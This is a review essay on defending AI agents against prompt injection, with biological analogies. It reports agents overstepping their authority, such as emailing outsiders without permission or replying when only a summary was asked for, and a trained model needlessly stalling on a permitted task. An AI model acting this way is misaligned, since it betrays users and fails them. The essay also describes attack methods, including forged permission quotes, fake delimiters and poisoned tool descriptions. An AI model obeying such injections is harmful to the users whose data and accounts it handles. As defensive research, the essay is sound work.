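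As with the sluggish copepods, CaMeL's zero attack success rate isn't evidence of resistance here, because an agent that can't do anything can't carry out an attacker's instructions either. The zero scores also don't show that CaMeL could never do such tasks. Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn tests because it would need extensive policies for each setting. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which real users could give when a new step came up. But anyone deploying CaMeL would have to write those policies and respond to the confirmation requests.

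*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026) tries to recover this lost utility by dropping the advance plan. It lets the agent work normally and checks where each action is going. Tools usually return an email's sender in a separate field from its body. SPILLWAY accepts a recipient if the user named it, or if it appears in such a field and isn't repeated in free text. It normally refuses an address that appears only in the body of an email. A few fixed rules and a second language model can restore legitimate calls that this check refuses. SPILLWAY also removes text that looks like an injected instruction before the agent reads it, and the second model can never approve a recipient found in the removed text.

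On AgentDojo, across three models, attacks reached the attacker's chosen target 30.5% of the time without a defence and never with SPILLWAY. With SPILLWAY, utility fell only from 54% to 52% without an attack. Under attack it rose from 42% to 47%, because the agent no longer read the text that would have distracted it. On AgentDyn, SPILLWAY again let no action reach an attacker's target. It completed 45% of tasks under attack, compared with 39% for ROPE, which checks whether sensitive arguments came from the user. Lim and colleagues did not run CaMeL, and they used a different model from those in Li and colleagues' main results, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

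SPILLWAY achieves this by guaranteeing less. Its main check covers where an action goes but not what it contains, so planted text could still alter a message sent to the right person. An attacker who sends an email also controls its sender field, which SPILLWAY would treat as a legitimate source of addresses. Lim and colleagues tested attacks of this kind, but only one worked even on the undefended agent, so the test could show little about how well SPILLWAY blocks them.

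The text-removal rules include the exact markers in AgentDojo's standard attack, so they look more effective than they would against new wording. But in a test with one model, the recipient check alone also stopped every attack. SPILLWAY did well against three newer kinds of attack too, though Lim and colleagues replayed existing attacks and didn't let an attacker adapt to SPILLWAY.

### What the guarantee covers

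CaMeL's central guarantee is that untrusted data can't add an action to the plan, though it may affect which branch of the plan the program takes (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Its policies also guarantee that an untrusted value can't enter an argument that requires a trusted one. Both guarantees depend on correct labels and correct software. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security, because some of Python's features make the flow of information hard to verify.

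It is hard to ensure that labels are correct. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. CaMeL's privileged model reads tool descriptions before it writes the plan, so a poisoned description would reach that model directly. The user's message is also a weak point, because the user may paste in a stranger's text.

Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The user asked for a summary to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data elsewhere. The coordinating agent included this instruction with the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. Peters-Gill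 and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached. In a larger test, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0% with the fix. The fix also reduced utility somewhat, though less with stronger models.

Private information can also leak without anyone sending it. If a plan opens a certain web page only when a confidential document mentions a merger, whoever runs the page can learn about the merger from the visit. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two indirect leaks like this, according to Narisetty and colleagues, and *PolicySniff* reports that a stricter mode deals with those cases. FIDES isn't designed to stop such leaks, because doing so would rule out almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private.

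A barrier also can't verify that permitted data is true. A false weather report like the one in AgentPI could make the agent take the wrong branch of a sound plan, and every check would pass because the plan hasn't changed. A rule could reject reports from unknown websites, much as AuthorityFlow does, but a trusted source can also be wrong.

### How well the counterpart works

The blood-brain barrier and its software counterparts fail in similar ways. The streptococcus that enters through a receptor for fats resembles a false fact in data the agent needs. The microbe inside an immune cell resembles an injection inside a trusted agent's request, and the brain regions without a barrier resemble tool descriptions. The biology is therefore a reasonable checklist for testing a barrier, though Peters-Gill and colleagues found the problem with requests between agents by analysing software. CaMeL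 and FIDES draw on research into information flow that dates from the 1970s, not on research into the brain.

The barriers are less alike in how they filter what reaches them. The blood-brain barrier responds to a molecule's physical and chemical properties, and anything that fits the right receptor may get in. CaMeL can block a valid email address because of where it came from, which a receptor can't do. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES are closer to the biology and have the same weakness, because a false "yes" looks the same as a true one.

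Separation works well when someone can specify the task before the agent reads anything untrusted. For example, CaMeL protects an agent that uses the company's own records to pay known suppliers, and this protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. On AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced utility by 7 percentage points and increased computing costs. It is much less suitable for an assistant that has to follow instructions in a colleague's email. SPILLWAY is the most promising barrier so far for that kind of work, but it still needs testing against attackers who know its decision procedure.

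## Recognising forged signals

An assistant that has to follow a colleague's emailed instructions must let email influence its decisions, so it needs a way to tell genuine messages from forged ones. Birds that cuckoos exploit have a similar problem, because they have to care for the eggs and chicks in their nest even though one of them may be a cuckoo's.

### Signatures on eggs

In many host species, each female lays eggs with a colour and pattern that stay much the same throughout her life and differ from those of other females. Biologists call this a signature. A parasite's egg can therefore resemble the host species' eggs without matching those in a particular nest. According to *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, signatures should work best when they vary widely between females and very little within one female's clutch.

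A host can catch more foreign eggs by noticing smaller differences or by laying more distinctive eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared these defences in Zambian warblers parasitised by the cuckoo finch. They replaced an egg in each nest with one from another female of the same species, recorded whether the parents threw it out, and measured how much the eggs differed in colour and pattern as a bird would see them. The tawny-flanked prinia had the most varied eggs but was the least discriminating. The red-faced cisticola had the least varied eggs and could detect differences about 40% smaller than the prinia could. In simulations of cuckoo finches laying at random, prinias rejected 49% of the parasitic eggs and cisticolas 52%. The two defences therefore seem about equally effective, although the cisticola figure is based on only seven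 real parasitic eggs.

Signatures can defeat even excellent forgeries. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, studied the fork-tailed drongo and the African cuckoo, whose eggs are on average almost identical. They swapped eggs between drongo nests in 114 experiments and used the results to model how drongos would respond to real cuckoo eggs. The model predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of them, because any one cuckoo egg matches the eggs of only a few drongos. If all drongos laid the same egg and all cuckoos copied it, the predicted rate would be 35.9%. In six experiments, drongos mistakenly threw out an egg of their own.

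AI agents are more like the drongos with identical eggs. Millions of people use the same few models, so wording that works on one user's agent will probably work on many others. Developers can add variety by changing how each agent presents outside text to the model, but an attacker who learns an agent's format can rewrite the injection to suit it.

Parasitic birds also adapt to their hosts, though only over generations, and the hosts' eggs then change again. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* compares prinia and cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. It argues that the cuckoo finch's eggs remain imperfect copies, despite evolving rapidly, because the prinia's egg patterns keep evolving away from them.

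### A password learned in the egg

Australia's superb fairy-wren checks its chicks by sound. *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* (Yong, 2012) describes how Diane Colombelli-Négrel and her colleagues discovered this by recording 15 nests continuously. While incubating, the mother sings a two-second trill about once every four minutes. After hatching, her chicks include one note from the trill in their begging calls. The note differs from brood to brood, and chicks that hatched in another female's nest used their foster mother's note, so they must have learned it in the egg.

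Adult wrens brought less food when researchers played them recordings of begging calls from chicks that weren't theirs. *Forging a New Link*, a blog post about the study, explains why cuckoo chicks usually lack the right note. The mother wren starts singing about ten days into incubation. Wrens hatch at about 15 days and cuckoos at about 12, so a wren embryo has about five days to learn the note and a cuckoo has about two. The researchers think two days may be too short, but Science News' *Birds have clever solution for a cuckoo conundrum* notes that nobody is sure why cuckoos fail to learn it. Cuckoo chicks also try out different calls after hatching, according to SciTechDaily, and may sometimes find one that works.

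The password is far from complete protection. In an earlier study by Naomi Langmore, which Yong cites, fairy-wrens abandoned only 40% of the nests that contained a lone bronze-cuckoo chick. In the other nests, some chicks may have produced a good enough call, or the parents may have kept feeding them despite the wrong one. The password's counterparts in software can fail in the same two ways.

### Marking untrusted text

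An agent's software has one advantage over a bird, because it fetched the outside text and can identify it. Getting the model to act on this information is the difficult part.

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways to mark untrusted text. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space in it with an unusual character. Encoding converts all of it into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. In each case, the developer explains the mark in the model's instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

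The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo documents containing injections and asked for summaries. Delimiting cut the attack success rate from about 60% to about 30%, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 handled it well. These were easy attacks, which only tried to make the model reply with a particular keyword, and nobody revised them to evade the marks. Spotlighting did much worse in the parameter poisoning tests described earlier, where the attack on Qwen still succeeded at least 69% of the time.

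As Hines and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who knows the delimiters can include a fake closing symbol, so that the text after it appears to be outside the marked block. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, try to prevent this by choosing a different pair of separators at random for each request. If an attacker knows the full list of *n* pairs and has to guess which one is in use, the chance of a successful attack is

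P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × b

where *b* is the average chance that an attack works even though the guess was wrong. With 100 pairs and *b* = 5%, P is 5.95%. With a million pairs, it is still 5%. A longer list can remove only the risk from correct guesses, which was less than one percentage point to begin with.

Long separators with clear labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while those made of emoji never brought *b* below 10%. A random emoji is as hard for an outsider to guess as a row of hash signs, so the difference must come from how the model interprets them. With the best separators, between 1.8% and 8.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The agent in these tests had no tools and only summarised text that the user had supplied.

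Secret codes work better in ordinary software. A bank's payment program might accept only orders that carry a code known to the customer, and refuse any others, however persuasive they are. A secret separator can provide equally good evidence that a sentence came from outside, but the model still reads the sentence, and nothing forces it to give the separator more weight than the wording. Ye and colleagues found that a message's style can outweigh its tags. A mark can settle whether an action goes ahead only if it is checked by a program that the wording can't influence, as CaMeL does with its labels.

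### Training models to respect the source

Developers can also train a model to take more notice of where text came from. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources, usually developer first, then user, then tool results, and the model learns to follow the higher source when they conflict. Structured queries separate instructions from data with reserved symbols. The software removes these symbols from incoming data so an outsider can't forge them, and developers train the model on examples in which it should ignore commands in the data. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys an injection.

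This training can make a model too reluctant to use what it reads. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to change a user's password with a verification code it could retrieve through its tools. The original model found the code and changed the password. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to complete the task without help. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that such training gives a model many examples of bad instructions in tool results and few of useful ones, so it learns to distrust both.

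In their alternative, a copy of the model first invents tasks that require it to follow a helpful instruction in a tool result. It solves these tasks, then writes injections to add to them. A second copy learns to give each next word the same probability with the injection present as the original model gave without it. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate for a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered utility without an attack by one percentage point. A newer version of SecAlign was about as secure but lowered utility by seven points. But Dhouib and colleagues used only fixed attacks, so it isn't clear how well either method would resist an attacker who studied the trained model.

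### When to reject a suspicious signal

Any check on a signal that a forger can imitate will reject some genuine signals and accept some forged ones. A reed warbler that rejects eggs more readily raises fewer cuckoos but throws out more of its own eggs. In 1989, the biologist Kern Reeve built on signal detection theory to develop acceptance threshold models for calculating how strict an animal should be.

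Let *p* be the share of signals that are forged. Rejecting a signal is a mistake if it was genuine (a false alarm), and accepting it is a mistake if it was forged (a miss). Rejection is the better choice if the expected cost of accepting is higher:

p × P(signal | forged) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × P(signal | genuine) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives the rule

P(signal | forged) / P(signal | genuine) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

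The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often forgeries look like this than genuine signals do. The rarer forgeries are, the stronger the evidence has to be to judge a signal forged.

Davies and colleagues (1996), in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism*, tested this by putting model eggs in reed warblers' nests. They calculated that warblers should accept a good imitation of their own eggs unless cuckoos parasitise more than 19% to 41% of nests. In Britain, cuckoos parasitised an average of 6% of nests, and the warblers usually accepted good imitations, but they usually rejected them after seeing a cuckoo at the nest.

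In the formula, the term (1 − p)/p is 15.7 when 6% of nests contain a cuckoo's egg, 4.3 at 19% and 1.4 at 41%. If the costs stay the same, an egg therefore has to look about 4 to 11 times more suspicious at the average British nest than at a nest where rejecting a good imitation just becomes worthwhile. After seeing a cuckoo, a warbler can reject an egg on evidence that would otherwise have been too weak, even though it is no better at telling the eggs apart.

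Fairy-wrens adjust their defences in much the same way. In *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk*, Kleindorfer, Evans and colleagues (2013) played the wrens the songs of three cuckoo species, and they reacted most strongly to the species most likely to parasitise them. In the main breeding season the wrens also came closer to the loudspeaker when the risk was higher, while at other times only their alarm calls increased.

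Reeve's predictions have held up fairly well in other animals. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, found 45 papers that used the models to form a hypothesis, and about 80% reported results that agreed with it. Reeve co-wrote this review. Most of the work it covers is on social insects, so it doesn't establish that the models work equally well for all animals.

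The same arithmetic is a problem for software that tries to detect injections. Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean documents. Of a million documents, 100 contain injections, and the detector catches 95 of these. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean documents. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct.

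Such a detector could still be worth using. Its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95 (95% divided by 1%), and (1 − p)/p is 9,999, so blocking a flagged document is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 105 times (9,999/95) as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true for an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters. Asking the user about each flagged document is less disruptive than blocking it, but someone who sees a hundred false alarms for every real one will soon start approving the documents without looking.

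If an attack campaign raised the share of injected documents to 1 in 100, about 49% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Like the warblers, a company could use a stricter threshold during a campaign. But it would have to notice the campaign first, and attackers can change their wording until the detector catches far fewer than 95% of injections.

### Injections that look like ordinary email

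Some injections look so much like legitimate messages that no threshold can separate them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that attacks will increasingly take this form. They base their analysis on contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004 as a theory of privacy. Its norms for sharing information depend on the setting. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's test result to the patient's doctor, but the doctor may not send it to the patient's employer.

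The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply to an agent's actions. The sender is whoever made the request, and the receiver is whoever gets the result. The subject is the person whose data or interests are involved. The information type is what the agent would send or do. The transmission principle is the condition that makes the flow acceptable, which for an agent is usually the authority the user has given it.

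On this view, an injection works by giving the agent a false value for one of the parameters. Text that imitates a system message falsifies the sender, and an invented approval falsifies the transmission principle. The information itself may be harmless. An email confirming that a contract has arrived is ordinary, and sending it is wrong only if the user didn't want it sent.

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, while the other said something neutral, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contained the commands typical of older injections. At distinguishing the two versions, Meta's injection detectors Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

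The detectors had almost no way to tell whether the claimed permission was false, because they saw only the email and the answer depended on what the user had told the assistant. The result therefore shows that an email alone isn't enough to judge a claim about someone else's wishes. It doesn't show that these detectors are bad at finding the commands they were built to find. In the threshold rule, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so adjusting the threshold can only block more of both versions or fewer of both.

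The researchers also gave the emails to two assistants that could send replies, one running on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on Meta SecAlign, the version of that model trained to resist injections. In half of the tests, the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should never have replied. In the other half, the user asked for replies. The table shows how often each model replied.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, claimed permission | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, claimed permission |
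|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign sent far more unauthorised replies than the original model. The false claim contributed little, raising the rate by only three or four percentage points in either model. Both models mostly treated a request for a summary as permission to reply. The developer's instructions may have contributed, because they told the assistant to send email directly whenever appropriate and not to check with the user.

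In another test with 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent any email. But the original model warned the user about 90% of the injections, as it had been told to, while SecAlign warned the user about only 55%. Like the agents that left planted instructions in a file, SecAlign often resisted an attack without helping the user deal with it.

SecAlign was too ready to act here, whereas Dhouib and colleagues found that similar training made models too hesitant. The studies used different base models and instructions, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, this kind of training may teach a model how to respond to text that looks like an injection, but not how to work out what the user has authorised. The model could then be either too ready or too hesitant to act when the text looks normal.

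Newer models did much better on the paired emails but not against an adaptive attacker. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, fewer than 1% of the original emails produced an unauthorised reply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the model rewrite the emails, giving it the assistant's instructions and feedback on each failure. In 150 scenarios, with up to 45 attempts at each, the success rate rose to 96.7%. The second copy usually invented an earlier message in which the user gave the assistant permission, and quoted it further down the email. The best of these emails also worked, unchanged, on GPT-5.4 63% of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro 93% of the time.

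The assistants also overstepped when nobody was attacking them. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's message combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised request to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

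### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian believe that better models won't fully solve the problem. Their informal argument runs as follows:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the situation, such as who asked for it and who approved it.
2. An attacker can give the agent a false account of these facts that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
3. When the agent has to decide, it can't distinguish the false account from a true one.
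4. An agent has to treat situations it can't distinguish in the same way.
5. Any agent will therefore carry out some attacks or block some legitimate requests.

It is hard to deny that appropriateness depends on the situation, as the earlier example of an instruction to delete a file showed.

Attackers can falsify anything an agent learns only from an email, but not everything the agent knows. For example, an outsider can write that the finance manager approved an invoice, but normally can't enter the approval in the company's accounts system or change what the user typed to the agent.

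The argument depends mostly on the claim that the agent can't tell the false account from a true one. In an appendix, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove what follows if it can't. Suppose a legitimate request and an attack look identical to the agent, and it acts on what it sees with probability *q*. It then carries out the attack with probability *q* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *q*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The proof is correct, but it assumes that such a pair exists. The researchers say this depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls, and that they haven't proved it for every agent.

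Their experiments don't establish it either. When the assistants wrote to outsiders without permission, they already had the information they needed, and one extra sentence from the user prevented most of the mistakes. In the attacks with invented messages, the user had asked only for a summary. A fixed rule that permission to send must come from the user's own instructions to the assistant would have stopped all of those attacks. It would also have blocked replies the user had authorised in an earlier email, but the user could give that permission again by telling the assistant directly. These are failures of judgement or design, and a better system could avoid many of them.

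Even when two situations look identical, the threshold rule gives the agent a sensible way to choose. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the decision depends only on how common forgeries are and what each mistake costs. Suppose that 1 in 100 emails claiming a manager's approval is forged, and that blocking a genuine one wastes $5 of someone's time. Refusing is the better choice if a forgery would cost more than $495 (99 × $5). The agent could reasonably confirm a meeting on this evidence but shouldn't pay a large invoice. It will still make mistakes, as reed warblers do, but the expensive ones can be rare.

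### Checking claims outside the text

One objection to the impossibility argument is that the agent can check the claims, for example by looking for the quoted message in the user's sent mail, looking for the approval in the accounts system, or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a reliable check distinguishes the legitimate request from the attack, but respond that each method of checking covers only some of the unlimited variety of situations attackers can invent.

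This response is weaker than it looks, because an agent doesn't need to check every story if it accepts only a short list of proofs. When a payment requires an entry in the accounts system, an attacker's reasons for paying without one make no difference. ScopeGate works on this principle, and it blocked all the unauthorised payments in its tests.

An agent that accepts only a short list of proofs will block legitimate requests that arrive in some other way, such as an approval that a manager gave by telephone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are right that this is a real drawback. But the manager can enter the approval in the system, and the request then goes through a few minutes late. Checking therefore reduces the trade-off, often greatly, without quite removing it. Asking the user has a similar drawback, and it works only if the questions are rare enough for the user to read them.

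As with the false error messages described earlier, proof of who sent a message doesn't show that the message is true. A criminal who has broken into a colleague's account would pass every test of the sender's identity, and the user may be no better able than the agent to notice.

Checks help least with claims about what would be good for the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. There may be no record of how impatient the client is. If the agent can't reach the user, it has to decide whether to act or wait from the email alone. The impossibility argument holds for an unsupervised agent in cases like this one. How much harm the agent can do then depends mainly on what it is allowed to do without asking.

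## Learning from past attacks

Barriers and source checks work the same way however many attacks they have met. Vertebrates also have a defence that improves with exposure. Developers have tried to give agents something similar, either by storing a record of attacks the agent has met or by training the model on attacks before release.

### Innate and adaptive immunity

Innate immunity acts within hours against features that many microbes share, such as molecules in the cell walls of bacteria, and responds in much the same way each time. Adaptive immunity takes days to build up but targets the particular microbe. The body makes billions of white blood cells with different receptors, because each cell assembles its receptor genes from randomly chosen pieces. When a microbe arrives, the few cells whose receptors fit some part of it (an epitope) multiply. The cells that make antibodies also mutate,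 and those that bind most tightly multiply most. Some of their descendants remain as memory cells, so the next response to that microbe is faster. The variety of receptors matters because the body meets unpredictable microbes, and even a million copies of one excellent receptor would leave it open to every microbe that receptor doesn't fit.

Insects have no antibodies, so the cockroaches, caterpillars and ants described earlier lack this system. The biological model for a learned defence is therefore how vertebrates fight infection, which is quite different from how a host might resist manipulation.

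### Artificial immune systems

Some randomly built receptors fit the body's own tissue. In a process called negative selection, the body removes many of the immature cells that react strongly to that tissue. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues copied this step in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994). They cut the data they wanted to protect into short strings, which they called "self". Their program then generated random strings, threw away any that matched self and kept the rest as detectors. If a detector later matched something in the data, the data had changed, perhaps because of a virus. Researchers soon applied the method to intrusion detection, which looks for signs of an attack on a computer or network. The method appealed to them because it seemed to need no examples of attacks.

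One difficulty is the number of candidates the program has to throw away. Suppose a random string has a chance *m* of matching any one normal string, and that there are *N* normal strings. If the matches are independent, the share of candidates that survive is

(1 − *m*)^*N*

With *m* = 1%, about 37% of candidates survive 100 normal strings, but only about 1 in 23,000 survive 1,000.

Stibor, Mohr and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (2005). They compared a later version of negative selection with a one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical technique that learns the boundary of normal data. The support vector machine needed only normal data to classify accurately, but negative selection also needed examples of abnormal data, so it had lost its main advantage.

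Negative selection would suit an email assistant even less. Nearly everything the assistant reads is both new to it and harmless, so unfamiliarity is weak evidence of an attack.

### A memory of attacks

*AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence modelled on a later stage of immunity, the body's memory of what it has already encountered. The defence, AgentAntibody, is meant to stop harmful actions that fit the user's request. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to handle requests for a quarterly financial report, and someone outside the company asks for it by email. Sending the report would fit the task and use the expected tool, but this user wants to approve any internal document before it leaves the company. The user never told the agent this, so the agent can learn it only from earlier cases.

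AgentAntibody stores what it learns in records called antibodies. The core of each record describes what the text tries to make the agent do, how the text presents this, and how it relates to the user's goal. The record also contains a short summary, conditions that support a match, exclusions that rule one out, a threshold and a response.

When outside text arrives, a language model picks out every passage that could influence the agent, including harmless ones, and describes each in the same three parts. It retrieves the records with the most similar summaries and scores how well the passage fits each part of the description, from 0 to 1. The strength of the match is

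*C* = ((*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) / 3) × *G*

where *G* is 0 if any exclusion holds and otherwise the share of the conditions that are met. For the email about the report, the three scores are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00, and both conditions hold, so *C* is 0.92. This exceeds the record's threshold of 0.75. If the user had already approved this disclosure, an exclusion would have reduced *C* to zero.

A match triggers the response stored in that record. Here, the agent finds the report but asks the user before sending it. Other responses remove the suspicious passage or change the agent's plan, and the agent continues with the rest of the task.

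AgentAntibody then updates its records based on the user's feedback. If the user reports an attack that matched no record, AgentAntibody creates one. If the attack matched a record but still succeeded, AgentAntibody strengthens the response. If the user reports a false alarm, it adds an exclusion, narrows the description or raises the threshold. A block that the user doesn't comment on counts only as weak evidence, because it may have been a mistake.

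Before saving a change, AgentAntibody removes names, addresses and other details specific to the attack, and tests whether the record still works on a paraphrase of the attack. This helps the record match new versions of the attack and makes it harder for an attacker to plant text in the agent's memory.

Weng and colleagues tested AgentAntibody on AgentDojo, AgentDyn and a new benchmark of requests that cross a user's unstated limits. Each simulated agent started with no records and faced 80 attacks. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the attack success rate was 35.0% over the first five attacks and 6.1% over all 80. The second figure includes the first five attacks, and the rate over the last 75 works out at about 4%.

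By the end, each agent had an average of only 2.4 records. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, AgentAntibody completed 53% of AgentDyn tasks, the same as the undefended agent. On AgentDojo, it completed 63%, compared with 70% for the undefended agent.

The researchers also removed one feature at a time, keeping the same model. The table shows how each removal affected attack success and the share of tasks completed under attack.

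| Version | AgentDojo: attacks / tasks | AgentDyn: attacks / tasks | Unstated limits: attacks / tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.8% / 57.5% | 11.7% / 42.8% | 2.5% / 99.0% |
| Stores exact text, not descriptions | 10.4% / 51.6% | 27.5% / 45.3% | 100% / 99.5% |
| Abandons the task after a match | 2.8% / 13.8% | 7.5% / 12.3% | 2.5% / 21.0% |
| Never revises a record | 6.1% / 54.2% | 18.7% / 41.1% | 5.6% / 99.0% |

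Remembering the exact text of past attacks did not help against requests that crossed an unstated limit, because each attack used different words. Abandoning the task after a match stopped slightly more attacks on two of the benchmarks but prevented most of the legitimate work.

The feedback is the weakest part of the evidence because it came from the benchmark's scoring program, which could report up to ten successful attacks and ten false alarms for each simulated agent. A real user would miss many attacks, since an agent that has obeyed an injection often writes a normal-looking reply. AgentAntibody creates a record only after an attack has succeeded, which is too late if the first attack empties an account.

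The researchers address the second problem with a "vaccine" of starting records. Three volunteers who hadn't seen the attacks each wrote three records for each agent. The vaccine cut the average attack success rate over all 80 attacks to 2.0%, but on AgentDyn it also reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility from 53% to 43% when there was no attack.

The new benchmark was also easy to learn, because each agent had just two unstated limits and faced 40 attacks on each. Nobody revised the attacks to avoid the stored records. The results are good evidence that an agent can learn a user's preferences from a few corrections, but much weaker evidence that it could resist a determined attacker.

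### Why successful attacks can make poor training data

Developers can also collect attacks before release by red-teaming, or attacking their own system to find weaknesses. They then train the model to resist the attacks that worked. Automated red-teaming often uses reinforcement learning. One model writes many injections, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that succeed.

An attacker trained this way can get a high score by repeating itself. To examine how this repetition affects the defence, He and colleagues ran two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of a user task and an attack from AgentDyn. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer found a working injection for 33.39% of the pairs and PISmith for 68.75%, so PISmith supplied more training examples. The researchers then trained the model separately on each set of attacks and tested it on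 40 pairs from AgentDojo, using three attack methods not used in its training. The most successful method worked 47.5% of the time after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

The table also includes PIPETTE, the generator that He and colleagues designed to produce more varied attacks. In "imitation" training, the model learns to copy the actions it took when no injection was present.

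| Attack generator | Qwen3-4B: training pairs broken | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement / imitation | Llama 3.1 8B: training pairs broken | Llama 3.1 8B after reinforcement / imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% / 15.0% | 25.2% | 25.0% / 15.0% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% / 12.5% | 27.3% | 27.5% / 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 70.5% | 20.0% / 2.5% | 41.1% | 10.0% / 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced the less robust model in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer, but outside the main result, the two models differed by only one or two successful attacks out of 40. These results suggest that PISmith's extra successes didn't make the model more robust, but they are too weak to show that more successful attackers generally produce worse defences.

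He and colleagues attribute this to repetition. PISmith and RL-Hammer both reward variety, but only in wording, and an attacker can change every noun while using the same trick. To measure variety in the tricks themselves, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent. They reduced these descriptions to a dictionary of basic strategies and scored how well it explained attacks from a different source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score stopped rising at about 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's did no better as training went on. PIPETTE's reached about 0.6.

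PIPETTE uses a similar score during training. A successful injection earns an extra reward of

1 − *E*

where *E* is how fully the strategies found so far explain it. A new wording of a familiar trick, with *E* = 0.9, earns 0.1, while a mostly new trick, with *E* = 0.2, earns 0.8. An unsuccessful injection earns nothing extra, which discourages the attacker from producing strange text merely to be different.

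This makes repetition a plausible explanation, but the sets of attacks also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled them. He and colleagues say they haven't shown that narrow coverage was the only cause. They also haven't compared the language model's scores with human judgements.

Training on better attacks can still make a model less useful. After imitation training on PIPETTE's attacks, Llama 3.1 8B completed 30% of tasks when there was no attack, down from 40%. The researchers' own training method avoids this loss by rewarding individual words as well as the final outcome. During training, they know where the injection is, so they can compare how likely the model would be to write each word if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it. They reward the words that are more likely when the model is told to ignore it. With this method, both small models completed slightly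 more tasks than before training.

The full system also did well against an adaptive attack that allowed up to 248 attempts at each pair. On the larger model GPT-OSS-20B, the attack success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. But the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have done much better.

### Counting techniques as well as successes

If repetition is the problem, developers need to know how many kinds of attack they have tried. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, propose reporting both the attack success rate and the range of techniques that worked. Their program, AutoPI, uses a published taxonomy with six classes, including obfuscation and social engineering, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, it writes an injection for one sub-technique after another. It can then revise the injections that fail, using another model's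 diagnosis of why they failed.

AutoPI succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques against the model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, while no other attacker in the comparison exceeded 65%. It also broke more than 70% of the scenarios, compared with 10.4% for AgentDojo's standard attack.

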